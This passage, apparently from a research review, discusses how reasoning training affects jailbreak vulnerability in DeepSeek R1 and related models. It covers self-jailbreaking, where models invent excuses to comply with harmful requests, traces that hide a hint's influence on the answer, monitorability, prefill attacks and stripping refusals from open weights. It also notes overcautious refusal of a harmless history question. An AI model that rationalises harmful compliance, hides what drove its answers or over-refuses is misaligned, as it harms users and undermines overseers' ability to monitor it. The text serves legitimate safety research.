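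Marjanović and colleagues also had R1 write jailbreaks, which mostly disguised malicious requests as harmless ones. These raised the share of harmful answers from 30.0% to 72.5% for R1 itself, from 18.0% to 66.0% for V3, and from 0.5% to 73.0% for Google's Gemma 2 9B. A model's record on plain requests was evidently a poor guide to how it would respond to these attacks. The experiment included no jailbreaks written by V3, so it cannot show that reasoning training made R1 better at writing them.

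The FlagEval results favour the reasoning model. The testers used 120 new harmful requests and 96 jailbreak prompts, and scored each answer with an existing grader called StrongREJECT:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, so a refusal scores 0 and a higher score means a more harmful answer. The GPT-5 models, which the testers considered safer than most, score close to 0, which confirms that lower scores are safer. R1-0528 was less vulnerable to jailbreaks than V3-0324, scoring 39.6% compared with 66.7%. With 96 prompts, the margin of error on this 27-point difference is about 14 points.

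Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*, found that whether R1 or V3 was safer depended on the kind of request. They wrote 3,100 test cases from a Chinese standard for generative AI services and ran them in Chinese and English. On plain requests, R1 had a higher unsafe rate than V3 in every category they scored, by an average of 13 points in Chinese and 49 in English. Under jailbreaks, R1 generally did slightly better than V3. One category covers violations of "core socialist values", which many readers would not count as harm, but the gap on plain requests was also large for discrimination and rights infringement.

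The table puts these results beside DeepSeek's own. It shows harmful or unsafe rates, or the harmfulness score in FlagEval's case.

| Test | V3, plain | R1, plain | V3, jailbreak | R1, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 17.6% | 25.2% | 36.4% | 85.9% |
| Marjanović and colleagues | 18.0% | 30.0% | 66.0% | 72.5% |
| Zhou and colleagues, AirBench and jailbreaks | 61.2% | 48.4% | 84.6% | 73.9% |
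| Ying and colleagues, English | 12.9% | 62.2% | mostly 95–100% | 85–95% |
| *FlagEval Findings Report*, later versions | 30.8% | 30.0% | 66.7% | 39.6% |

Some of the disagreement may come from testing different model versions. FlagEval tested updates of both models, and DeepSeek could have changed their safety training between releases. But Zhou and colleagues also found R1 more resistant to jailbreaks, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

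The studies also used different attacks. V3 failed almost every time in the two academic tests, which left little room for R1 to do worse, but it failed 36.4% of the time against DeepSeek's templates. Zhou and colleagues saw cases where R1 identified a disguised danger in its reasoning trace and answered fairly safely. Reasoning could plausibly help against disguised requests and hurt against attacks that rely on firm instructions, but none of these studies separated the two types of attack.

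FlagEval's results for models that can run with thinking on or off are also mixed. Turning thinking on raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on plain harmful requests from 18.3% to 32.5% but cut its jailbreak score from 75.0% to 33.3%. Both scores rose for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and fell slightly for DeepSeek V3.1.

### Before and after reasoning training

The evidence is more consistent when researchers start with a finished assistant. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) put 1,000 harmful questions to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen assistant and to several Qwen-based reasoning models. The assistant gave harmful answers to 16.7% of the questions. The rate was 60.4% for s1.1, which other researchers had made by fine-tuning that assistant on 1,000 reasoning examples, and 29.5% for a similar model called LIMO. DeepSeek's distilled model scored 50.7%, but this comparison is less direct because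 DeepSeek started from a Qwen model without assistant training.

In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) found the same effect across models from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. On 313 plainly harmful requests, without any jailbreak, attack success rates were below 5% for the original models and between 60% and 95% for the reasoning versions. The reasoning models came from several families, and their developers had used fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or both. Yong and Bach limited each trace to 500 tokens, which is short for such models and may have affected the rates. Even so, training on mathematics, science or code alone can badly weaken an existing assistant's refusals.

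Kimi K2 Thinking resisted attacks far better than the ordinary Kimi K2, so reasoning training does not always make a model more vulnerable. Its developer may have included safety training alongside the reasoning training. The reasoning training for s1.1 included no safety training.

### Why the refusals weaken

A simple explanation is forgetting. If none of the new training examples contains a refusal, nothing in the training preserves the model's tendency to refuse. This would also explain why fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals in ordinary chat models.

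Yong and Bach think that reasoning models can still recognise harm, but that this no longer leads reliably to a refusal. When they asked the models whether the same requests were safe, the models correctly labelled 95–99% of them as unsafe.

In many of the traces, the model noted the problem and then supplied an excuse that the user had not given. Asked how to steal customers' card details, for example, a model might write that the user is a security professional testing a shop's defences. Other traces treated the request as hypothetical or as material for fiction. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. They used GPT-5 to find such sentences and checked its results against 250 traces they had labelled by hand. Self-jailbreaking appeared in roughly 20–60% of the successful attacks, depending on the model. Yong and Bach found none of the typical phrases in s1.1's training data, so its makers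 had not taught it these excuses.

The excuse could be a cause of the harmful answer or just text that accompanies it. To test this, Yong and Bach looked at the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally at each layer. They found a direction v in these numbers that separates complying from refusing, and a similar one for how harmful a request appears to the model. They then measured how strongly an activation h points in a given direction:

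projection = ⟨h, v⟩ / ‖V‖

The numerator is large when h and v point the same way. Dividing by ‖V‖, the combined length of the direction vectors from all layers, makes the layers comparable.

The 7-billion-parameter s1.1 already leaned strongly towards compliance at the end of the user's request, before any reasoning, while the Qwen assistant it came from leaned towards refusal. The excuses in s1.1's reasoning therefore cannot be the whole cause of its compliance, but they did have an effect. In 102 traces, Yong and Bach stopped at a self-jailbreaking sentence and had the model rewrite it until it contained no excuse. The original sentences raised the compliance measure by 3.1 on average and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9, while the replacements changed both by 0.2 or less. When the researchers artificially raised perceived harmfulness after an excuse, the model refused more often.

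This is good evidence that the text of the trace affects the answer, at least in s1.1, the model used for most of this analysis. But many traces contained no excuse, so a large share of the harmful answers remains unexplained.

Reasoning training may also make harmful answers more useful. Zhou and colleagues took AirBench questions that both models in a pair had answered unsafely and had two reward models rate the answers for helpfulness. The reasoning models' answers generally scored higher and were more detailed and better organised. In the phishing test, the average score for social-engineering skill, on a scale of 0 to 5, was 2.17 for V3 and 2.89 for R1. These scores come from other language models, which may give higher scores to longer, more polished answers, and no one checked whether the advice would work. If the answers did become more dangerous in this way, counting unsafe answers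 would not show it.

### The cost of restoring refusals

A developer can train a reasoning model to refuse again, but this may damage its reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) traces the idea to the "alignment tax" that researchers had measured in ordinary language models, where safety training reduced skills such as translation and reading comprehension. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the version for reasoning models as a change in performance:

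Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀)

J is reasoning performance, θ₀ is the set of weights before safety training, and θ is the set of weights after it. If Δ is negative, the size of the drop is the safety tax.

Huang and colleagues, who coined the term "safety tax", trained s1.1 on 1,000 safety examples of two kinds. Their own dataset, DirectRefusal, pairs each harmful question with a short fixed reasoning trace and a refusal. SafeChain, a dataset by other researchers, contains long traces of reasoning about the request. Average accuracy covers three tests in mathematics and science.

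| Model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen assistant | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1 (reasoning model) | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1 with DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1 with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated s1.1's harmful answers but lowered its accuracy by 30.9 points, leaving it less accurate than the assistant it was built from. SafeChain lowered s1.1's accuracy by 7.1 points and removed only about half of its harmful answers. For LIMO, SafeChain lowered accuracy on the science test from 49.5% to 41.4% and slightly increased harmful answers.

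The SafeChain paper reported better safety with no such loss, and even gains on some reasoning tests. Noise could explain part of the disagreement, since one of the three tests has only 30 problems and SafeChain's loss on it amounts to three problems. How well the data matches the model may also matter. A larger R1 distilled model produced SafeChain's traces, and when Huang and colleagues trained DeepSeek's distilled Qwen on them, it lost only one point on the science test. However, its rate of harmful answers fell by only 8.6 points.

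### Safety data for reasoning models

Reasoning may make a model safer if the model is trained to use its trace to examine the request. Researchers at OpenAI proposed this in 2024 as deliberative alignment, in which a model learns written safety policies and reasons about them before it answers. The approach could address self-jailbreaking directly, because checking a request against a policy may lead the model to reject an excuse it has invented for complying.

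STAR-1, a public set of 1,000 examples, applies a similar idea to open-weight models, with reasoning based on AI companies' usage policies. Its creators reported that training on it made the R1 distilled models safer and preserved their reasoning ability. Yong and Bach got a similar result with far fewer safety examples. They added 50 examples from STAR-1 to the original 1,000 in s1.1's training set and trained the 7-billion-parameter model again, starting from the Qwen assistant. The new model refused more than 95% of the requests on the safety tests, with no reported loss in mathematics or science.

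This seems to conflict with the safety tax, but the two experiments trained the models differently. Huang and colleagues added safety training after the reasoning training and included no reasoning problems, while Yong and Bach mixed the two kinds of training. Huang and colleagues limit their claim about a trade-off to training in sequence. DeepSeek's last training stage also combined safety and reasoning rewards, so Huang and colleagues' figures are a poor estimate of how much reasoning ability R1 would have lost with better safety training.

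More recently, researchers have tried to reduce the safety tax, though they do not treat it as solved. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning during safety training, and cites evidence that shorter safety traces give a better trade-off between safety and reasoning. *SAVeR²* first teaches the model to reason about safety, then uses reinforcement learning with several checkable rewards.

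Higher refusal rates can also overstate the gain. *RealSafe-R1* (2025) presents versions of the R1 distilled models that were trained for safety, according to its title, without compromising their reasoning. One of its examples of a harmful request is a question about ways of executing a person. The original 32-billion-parameter model began to list methods that governments have used, while the RealSafe version refused. A history student could ask the same question, so this refusal may not be an improvement. A fair test of safety training has to include harmless questions that sound dangerous, as Zhou and colleagues' test did.

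An open-weight reasoning model can do well on a standard test. In FlagEval's evaluation, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 0% under jailbreaks at all three reasoning settings and at most 2.5% on plain harmful requests. FlagEval had no version of gpt-oss without reasoning training, so its results can't show how much the reasoning contributed.

Safety training can also work without removing the excuses from the trace. In Yong and Bach's retrained model, about 37% of the safe responses still came with a self-jailbreaking trace. The model had become less compliant overall and refused despite such reasoning.

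## Whether the reasoning trace explains the answer

Anyone who runs R1 can read pages of working before the answer, and many researchers assume that this trace shows why the model answered as it did. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought and found that 21.7% based a method or a safety argument on the trace being a true account of the model's computation. Among medical papers, 14 of 35 did so. The overall percentage is approximate because GPT-4o sorted the papers from excerpts.

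For the trace to make a model well understood, four things have to be true:

- The text of the trace affects the answer.
- The trace states the factors that decided the answer.
- People can read it.
- Someone who is able to act on it does read it.

A trace can meet some of these conditions and fail others. It might affect the answer but leave out the main reason for it, or be readable but produced on a computer where only the attacker can see it.

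### Whether the trace affects the answer

Researchers can test whether a reasoning trace explains the answer by changing the trace and seeing whether the answer changes. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's working on the square root of 144. The model still answered 12, which suggests that the step had little effect. Such results are hard to interpret, though, because a model can have several internal routes to the same answer and may use another when one is blocked. An edited trace may also look so unlike the model's own writing that the model behaves oddly for that reason alone.

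For R1-type models, the evidence suggests that the trace affects the answer. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) found that writing out reasoning improved the distilled R1 models' answers in a range of fields, and that small changes to the models' activations during the reasoning could flip the final answer. Yong and Bach's experiment with s1.1 also supports this, since rewriting a single self-jailbreaking sentence changed how strongly the model leaned towards compliance.

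However, a trace can affect the answer in ways that don't depend on its meaning. Every extra token gives the model more computation before it answers. Barez and colleagues cite work in which models solved more problems after researchers added meaningless filler such as dots. They also cite work in which models trained on corrupted traces did about as well as models trained on correct ones. Some of the benefit of a long trace may therefore come from its length.

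### The hint test

Researchers often test whether a trace states the real reasons for an answer by asking the model a multiple-choice question twice. One version includes a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C. If the model chooses A without the hint and C with it, the hint probably caused the change. A judge then checks whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

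faithfulness rate = (changed answers whose trace acknowledges the hint) / (answers the hint changed)

Suppose the testers ask 200 questions, the hint changes 40 answers, and 16 of those 40 traces mention it. The rate of disclosure is 16/40, or 40%. The calculation excludes the other 160 questions because the hint had no visible effect on them. In the 24 traces that omit the hint, a reader would typically find an argument for the hinted answer and no sign that the hint influenced it.

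Barez and colleagues describe a case where researchers also examined a model's internal activity. The researchers gave a Claude model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4, and it wrote what read like an ordinary forward calculation ending in 4. Its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value would lead to 4.

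In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran the hint test on R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, R1 acknowledged it 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) used the same six kinds of hint on 12 models that he describes as open-weight. He tested them on 498 questions, 300 from the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Across 41,832 runs, the hints changed 10,276 answers, not counting a hint that only reordered the options.

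Young scored the traces in two ways. In the main method, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace depended on the hint to reach its answer. The second method first searched for telling phrases, then sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three language models.

| Model | Developer | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | DeepSeek | 89.9% | 97.6% |
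| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | AI2 | 81.0% | 71.9% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | StepFun | 75.3% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | MiniMax | 73.1% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Alibaba | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | Baidu | 62.8% | 75.1% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | NVIDIA | 60.9% | 67.4% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | AI2 | 56.9% | 80.2% |
| QwQ-32B | Alibaba | 56.3% | 66.5% |
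| Seed-1.6-Flash | ByteDance | 39.7% | 37.1% |

Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest-ranked model, may not belong in the comparison, because Young lists its size as undisclosed, which would be strange for a model whose weights are public. Among the other models, size explains very little of the variation in faithfulness. The newer DeepSeek and Alibaba models are more faithful than their predecessors, so developers may have improved faithfulness through training, though perhaps not on purpose.

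The kind of hint mattered about as much as the model. Traces acknowledged the hint in 35.5% of cases when it was a supposed earlier answer by the model itself, 53.9% when it was a professor's opinion, and 79.4% when it was an answer key obtained without authorisation. Young suggests that safety training may encourage models to mention rule-breaking. He also cites Cornish and Rogers, who tested R1 on logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If this pattern is general, traces are least informative about influences that look innocent, such as deference to the user.

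The faithfulness rate also doesn't measure how often a model follows hints. Multiplying the share of answers that hints changed by the share of those changes that went unacknowledged gives a rough rate of silent influence. For R1 this is 41.2% × 25.2%, or about 10% of all hinted questions. Qwen3.5-27B and Seed-1.6-Flash both come out at about 14%. Qwen's faithfulness rate is almost 30 points higher, but it followed hints twice as often. MiniMax-M2.5 has nearly the same faithfulness rate as R1 but half as much silent influence. These products are approximate because the two rates cover slightly different sets of hints, but they would still be useful to someone choosing a model.

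### Why the results for R1 differ

Young offers three explanations of the large gap between 39% and 74.8% for nominally the same model: his hints were more explicit, the hosting service may have supplied a later version of R1, and his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

The wording of the hints could easily account for much of the gap. Chen and colleagues used Python code to hint at the grader's expected answer, while Young described an automated grading system in plain English. His hint about the stolen answer key explicitly told the model to use the information. An obvious hint is easier to follow and to mention. In Young's experiment, changing the kind of hint moved the average rate by 44 points.

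The choice of judge also affects the rate. R1's rose from 74.8% to 94.8% on the same traces when Young switched to the phrase search and panel. The two methods differed most on the professor, where they gave average rates of 53.9% and 97.3%. Many traces apparently mentioned the professor without crediting the opinion as a reason for the answer, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that is enough. The ranking of models also changes between the two methods, although Young maintains that it is stable. In his table, Qwen3.5-27B moves from seventh to first, and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think from third to ninth.

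Nobody has tested the explanation about model versions, so it remains a guess. R1 seems to have no single faithfulness rate, because any figure depends on the hint and on the standard for acknowledging it. Even by Young's main figure, R1 did not acknowledge the hint in a quarter of the answers that the hint influenced.

Reasoning models still do much better on this test than ordinary ones. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), Chua and Evans found that reasoning models mentioned such cues significantly more often, across different kinds of cue. Barez and colleagues report the figures as 59% for R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3. Chua and Evans hypothesise that rule-based rewards encourage faithfulness, which would be a side effect because such rewards don't depend on the content of the trace. R1's trace probably reveals more about why it gave its answer than V3's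 explanation does.

What people learn about the hint's role also depends on whether they read the trace or only the final answer. Using keywords alone, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young calls this suppression, but the gap could arise without any special tendency to hide the hint, because a short final answer leaves out most of the trace anyway. Either way, a company that logs only the answers would lose most of the information.

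### Incomplete or unfaithful

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) replies to an earlier version of the paper by Barez and colleagues and argues that the hint test confuses an unfaithful trace with an incomplete one. A model computes many things in parallel, but a trace is a single sequence of text, so it has to leave something out. A trace that omits the hint might still accurately describe the part of the computation it covers.

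Zaman and Srivastava replaced traces that had failed the hint test with three dots to show that such traces can matter. If the answer changed, the trace had been contributing to it. The answer changed for more than 20% of the traces in many settings, and for up to 72% in a later test on larger models. Most of the experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The larger models were Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and did not include R1.

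They also asked whether a model would mention the hint if it had more chances. For each question they generated 128 responses and kept the n responses that switched to the hinted answer. If c of these mention the hint, the chance that a random selection of k responses includes at least one mention is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If one response in ten mentions the hint, faithful@1 is 10% and faithful@5 is 1 − 126/252, or 50%. With the professor hint, Google's Gemma 3 4B reached almost 90% at k = 16, while the two small Llama models stayed below 50%. With hints in metadata or in visual marks, the small models' rates barely rose at all.

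Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign of incompleteness. That seems too generous, because faithful@k rises with k whenever even one response mentions the hint, as the example shows. The measure separates hints that a model sometimes mentions from hints that it almost never mentions. But a user normally reads only one trace, so faithful@1 is the relevant figure for that user.

Their judge was also weak. Only 36% of the traces it marked as mentioning the hint did, and it found only 31% of the traces that mentioned it. The conclusions held when the researchers repeated some of their tests on traces that contained no hint words, but they do not report such a check for faithful@k, where every extra response is another chance for a false positive.

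Their causal analysis is more convincing. Let p(x, c) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer when it receives question x and trace c. Let x′ be the question with the hint, and c′ a trace that the model wrote after seeing the hint but that does not mention it. Then

direct effect = average of [p(x′, c) − p(x, c)]

indirect effect = average of [p(x, c′) − p(x, c)]

The indirect effect is the change caused by the new trace alone, since the question no longer contains the hint. If the probability rises from 10% to 30% when the researchers swap in the new trace, the indirect effect is 20 percentage points. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, so the traces carried part of the hint's influence. But when the hint was in metadata, the trace pushed Qwen3-32B away from the hinted answer.

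This is good evidence that a trace can shape an answer without mentioning the hint. It is less reassuring for someone who wants to know why the model answered as it did, because the trace carries the hint's influence without revealing it. Barez and colleagues accept that a faithful trace need only report the causally important factors, not every internal computation. A hint that reversed the answer is surely one of those factors. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all traces are faithful, and both papers recommend checking traces with causal tests. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether to call a trace "unfaithful" when it omits something important.

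### Usefulness without full faithfulness

A safety team may not need a complete explanation. If a model plans a cyberattack step by step in its trace, a reader can detect the plan even if the trace leaves out why the model agreed to help. Researchers use the term monitorability for how well a reader of the trace can detect or predict a given behaviour.

The main argument for monitorability is that when a task takes more steps than a model can do internally, the trace has to hold intermediate results, which anyone can read. A model can answer an easy question without writing anything down, so its trace may be a justification added afterwards. Chen and colleagues' low rates come from multiple-choice questions with a planted answer, which a model can simply adopt, so they may be weak evidence about a long piece of dangerous planning.

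*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes two scores that do not require access to a model's internal computation. Legibility measures whether the person who asked the question could follow the trace. Coverage measures whether the trace contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the same answer. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rates each trace from 0 to 4 on both. To check the scorer, the researchers damaged good traces by encoding the text or removing steps, and the relevant score fell as it should.

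On difficult problems that the models had solved, R1 scored 99.2% for legibility and 98.1% for coverage. Alibaba's Qwen3 235B scored lowest of the five models on both measures, with 97.3% and 95.3%. A model would average 99.2% if about 3% of its traces lost one point and the rest were perfect. Some of R1's traces, though, lacked most of the calculations that the answer required.

These results show that traces on hard problems usually contain a usable line of reasoning, but not that the model followed it, because a complete derivation earns full marks however the model reached its answer. Emmons and colleagues therefore keep faithfulness separate and present the scores as a complement to other tests. The scores also cover only correct answers to problems in benchmarks such as GPQA and the AIME mathematics competition. Many harmful requests, such as those for a known recipe or a standard piece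 of malicious code, mostly require recall, and the argument from difficulty is much weaker for them.

### Whether people can read the traces

DeepSeek's language reward reduced the language mixing seen in R1-Zero but did not end it. In the company's trial, the reward also made the model slightly worse at coding. Emmons and colleagues found that R1 still occasionally switched to Chinese when the question was in another language. It was the only one of the five models to do so.

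A trace in the right language can still be tiring to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) recruited 100 people to rate four kinds of trace for questions about when events happened. Each person saw five examples of one kind. The table gives two of the ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Kind of trace | "I understood the reasoning" | Mental demand |
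|---|---|---|
| R1's own trace | 3.46 | 4.65 |
| Summary of R1's trace | 4.55 | 2.87 |
| Explanation written afterwards | 4.27 | 2.92 |
| Short correct trace generated by a program | 4.56 | 2.31 |

R1's traces scored lowest on every measure of interpretability and were by far the most mentally demanding to read. Still, 3.46 is above the middle of the scale, so readers could follow them to some extent. Groups of 25 are small, and five questions of a single type cannot represent everything R1 writes, but the difference in mental demand is large enough to take seriously.

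These ratings seem to contradict R1's 99.2% for legibility, probably because the two studies measured different things. Emmons and colleagues used a language model as the reader and told it not to penalise long traces or wrong turns, which tire human readers. Marjanović and colleagues noticed both in R1. In tests with tricky sentences, the model often kept reasoning after reaching an answer, and it sometimes got stuck in repetitive loops even on the simple sentences included for comparison.

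Some companies show users a summary in place of the trace, which adds another step between the reader and the model. In this study, a different model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the summaries, and they also lacked anything that R1's trace had left out. The participants also rated "faithfulness", but only as agreement with the facts in the question. They could not tell whether a trace reflected what had happened inside the model.

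Bhambri and colleagues then trained four small models on each kind of trace. Training on R1's traces gave the most accurate answers in three of the four models, and the program's short traces were among the least useful. The traces that help a model learn evidently differ from those that help a person understand, so developers who train only for accuracy have little reason to expect readable traces.

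### Answers in the activations before they appear in the trace

All these methods work only with the model's text. Researchers who have the weights can also measure the model's activations as it writes. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) did this for R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b to find out when each model's final answer first becomes detectable.

Researchers compared three ways of predicting the answer from an unfinished trace. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict the model's final answer from its activations. The probe combines information from all the tokens so far, because classifiers that looked at one token at a time did little better than guessing. They also used forced answering, which means stopping the model partway and having it answer immediately. Finally, they gave the unfinished trace to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked it to name the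 option the trace had settled on or reply that it could not tell.

On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning. The model reading the text caught up only later. On the harder GPQA questions, all three started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues summarise the difference by comparing how quickly the probe and the text reader improve:

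performativity = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of text-reader accuracy|

A value near zero means that the activations and the text progress together. R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. gpt-oss-120b scored 0.435 and 0.227, so its written reasoning lagged noticeably behind its activations even on the hard GPQA questions.

In one example, R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe's confidence in option B was above 90% before the trace began, and it did not change as R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. In another example, about the programming language Python, the probe first predicted an answer that was right for an older version. Its prediction switched at about the point where the trace reached the difference between the versions, so the internal change coincided with the written reasoning.

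The researchers call the first pattern performative, and the word "theater" in their title suggests pretence, but a milder reading is possible. A person who is fairly sure of an answer may still go through the alternatives, and R1's training rewarded correct answers without penalizing unnecessary checking. The text reader could also decline to answer, so part of its delay may reflect caution. Still, a trace that treats the question as open when the activations already point firmly to one option gives people a wrong idea of how uncertain the model is.

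Passages where the model backtracks or has a sudden realisation were somewhat informative. They were about twice as common per step in traces where the probe was less confident (0.045) as in highly confident traces (0.020). Boppana and colleagues state in their summary that such passages occur "almost exclusively" alongside large internal shifts, which is a stronger claim than these figures support. When they checked whether the passages coincided with changes in the probe's confidence, the results differed between models and question sets, and depended heavily on how they defined a change.

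On MMLU, stopping R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence kept 97% of the model's accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% of its accuracy and used half as many tokens. Much of R1's written reasoning thus adds little to its accuracy, even on some hard questions.

The smaller distilled models behaved differently on the same MMLU questions. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the probe's accuracy began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. A weaker model presumably has to work out answers that a larger one can recall, which would make its trace a better guide to its progress. This is mildly encouraging because most people can run only the small versions.

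For safety, the timing of a decision to comply matters more than the timing of a multiple-choice answer. There is less evidence about compliance, but Yong and Bach found that the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 already leaned towards it before writing any reasoning. Part of the reason the model agreed to help would therefore lie outside its trace.

### The case that reasoning is latent

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, draws a general conclusion from results like these. Wang distinguishes three things that usually increase together when a model reasons for longer: the visible text, the sequence of internal states, and the amount of computation. Each could be the main cause of the better answers. If the main cause is the text, changing a step in it should change the answer. If it is computation, meaningless tokens should help about as much as a real argument. If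 it is the internal states, the answer should often be detectable before it appears in the text, and changing those states should alter the reasoning even when the text is missing.

Wang finds some support for all three. Filler tokens help on certain tasks, which favours computation. When a system has to pass its written steps to an external program, those steps clearly matter. But Wang judges the case for internal states to be the strongest overall. In some of the experiments Wang cites, hidden states showed whether an intermediate answer was correct before the text did. In others, steering a few internal features improved reasoning without any written trace.

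This is a position paper, and Wang presents the conclusion as a working assumption that better experiments could overturn. Many of the studies it draws on changed the text, the internal states and the amount of computation at the same time. The GPQA results are also a reason not to treat the text as a mere by-product, since R1's activations did not contain the answer early on and the text and the probe progressed together. The model probably uses its text as a scratchpad on hard problems and much less on easy ones. If so, the trace records only part of the reasoning, and how much it records depends on the task.

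### What each method can establish

Researchers can also study a trace by resampling: they have the model continue many times from the same point, with and without a particular sentence, and compare the answers. This shows how much the sentence affects the answer, using continuations the model would naturally write. Boppana and colleagues note that resampling can require too much computation for models with hundreds of billions of parameters or very long traces. R1 has both.

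| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hint test | Whether a trace acknowledges one known influence | Whether it omits influences that nobody planted |
| Deleting or replacing text | Whether the answer depends on that text | Whether the lost content or the unnatural edit caused a change |
| Resampling | How far a sentence shifts later answers | What happens inside the model |
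| Legibility and coverage scores | Whether a reader can follow a sufficient argument | Whether the model used that argument |
| Probes | What information the activations contain, and when | Whether the model uses that information |
| Changing activations | Whether an internal state affects the answer | What the state represents, and what else the change disturbed |

Probe results are the easiest to overstate, because a probe can predict the answer from information that the model has but might not be using. Forced answering strengthens Boppana and colleagues' case because the model itself produces the answer from the unfinished trace. Even so, their work shows when R1 has settled on an option but provides little evidence about why it chose that option.

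Much of this research depends on open weights. Boppana and colleagues recorded activations at every layer and every token, which outsiders cannot do with a model behind a company's service. Open weights also help studies that need only the text. Emmons and colleagues limited their comparison to models whose raw traces they could obtain, which were Google's own and three open-weight ones. With this access, outsiders can understand R1 better than most closed models and check each other's claims about it. An organisation that runs R1 can also use a probe to monitor its own copy's activations alongside the text. But none of these methods yet fully explains why R1 produced a particular answer.

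### Who reads the trace

Emmons and colleagues designed their legibility score assuming that the first person to monitor a model's output is the person who wrote the prompt. This assumption suits an honest user, who may spot a mistake in the reasoning or notice that an agent has begun to follow instructions hidden in a web page. But a legible trace doesn't help prevent misuse when someone runs a private copy of a model to get dangerous instructions, because the only person reading the trace is the one who wants those instructions.

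A company that hosts a model can scan its reasoning traces as well as its answers. DeepSeek does not receive the traces from copies that others run privately, so it could not scan them even if they were perfectly faithful.

Anyone with a copy of the model also controls the trace and can write its opening, as in a prefill attack. A saved trace is therefore weak evidence of what the model would have written on its own, unless the investigator knows who controlled the input. Users can turn off reasoning in models such as DeepSeek V3.1, and anyone who runs a model locally can discard the trace after each answer.

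Retraining changes the trace more permanently, and it can be inexpensive. Bhambri and colleagues taught models of up to 8 billion parameters to reason in different styles, using fewer than 4,000 training questions and a single graphics processor. Their research was harmless, but others could retrain a model as easily, so a score for faithfulness or legibility applies only to the version researchers tested. Emmons and colleagues want developers to measure monitorability before each release, because changes in training could reduce it. With an open-weight model, many of those changes happen after release, where the developer cannot see them. A business that fine-tunes R1 can repeat the measurements on its own version, but someone who retrains it to do harm has no reason to.

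## Experiments that remove safety fine-tuning and measure what remains

Developers cannot see how people modify a model once its weights are public, but researchers can make the same modifications to their own copies. They remove the model's refusals, then measure how often it complies with dangerous requests and how much of its ability remains. Both measurements matter because a model that complies with every request is of little use to an attacker if it has lost the relevant knowledge, such as chemistry.

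*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) recommends tampering tests for closed models too. In its experiments, the success of some tampering attacks correlated with the success of input attacks held back for comparison. Tampering tests can therefore give evaluators some warning of jailbreaks that nobody has found yet.

### Why refusal comes off easily

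A language model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training. Safety fine-tuning comes afterwards and mainly teaches the model when to withhold that knowledge. Studies of models' responses and activations suggest that this learned behaviour is fairly shallow.

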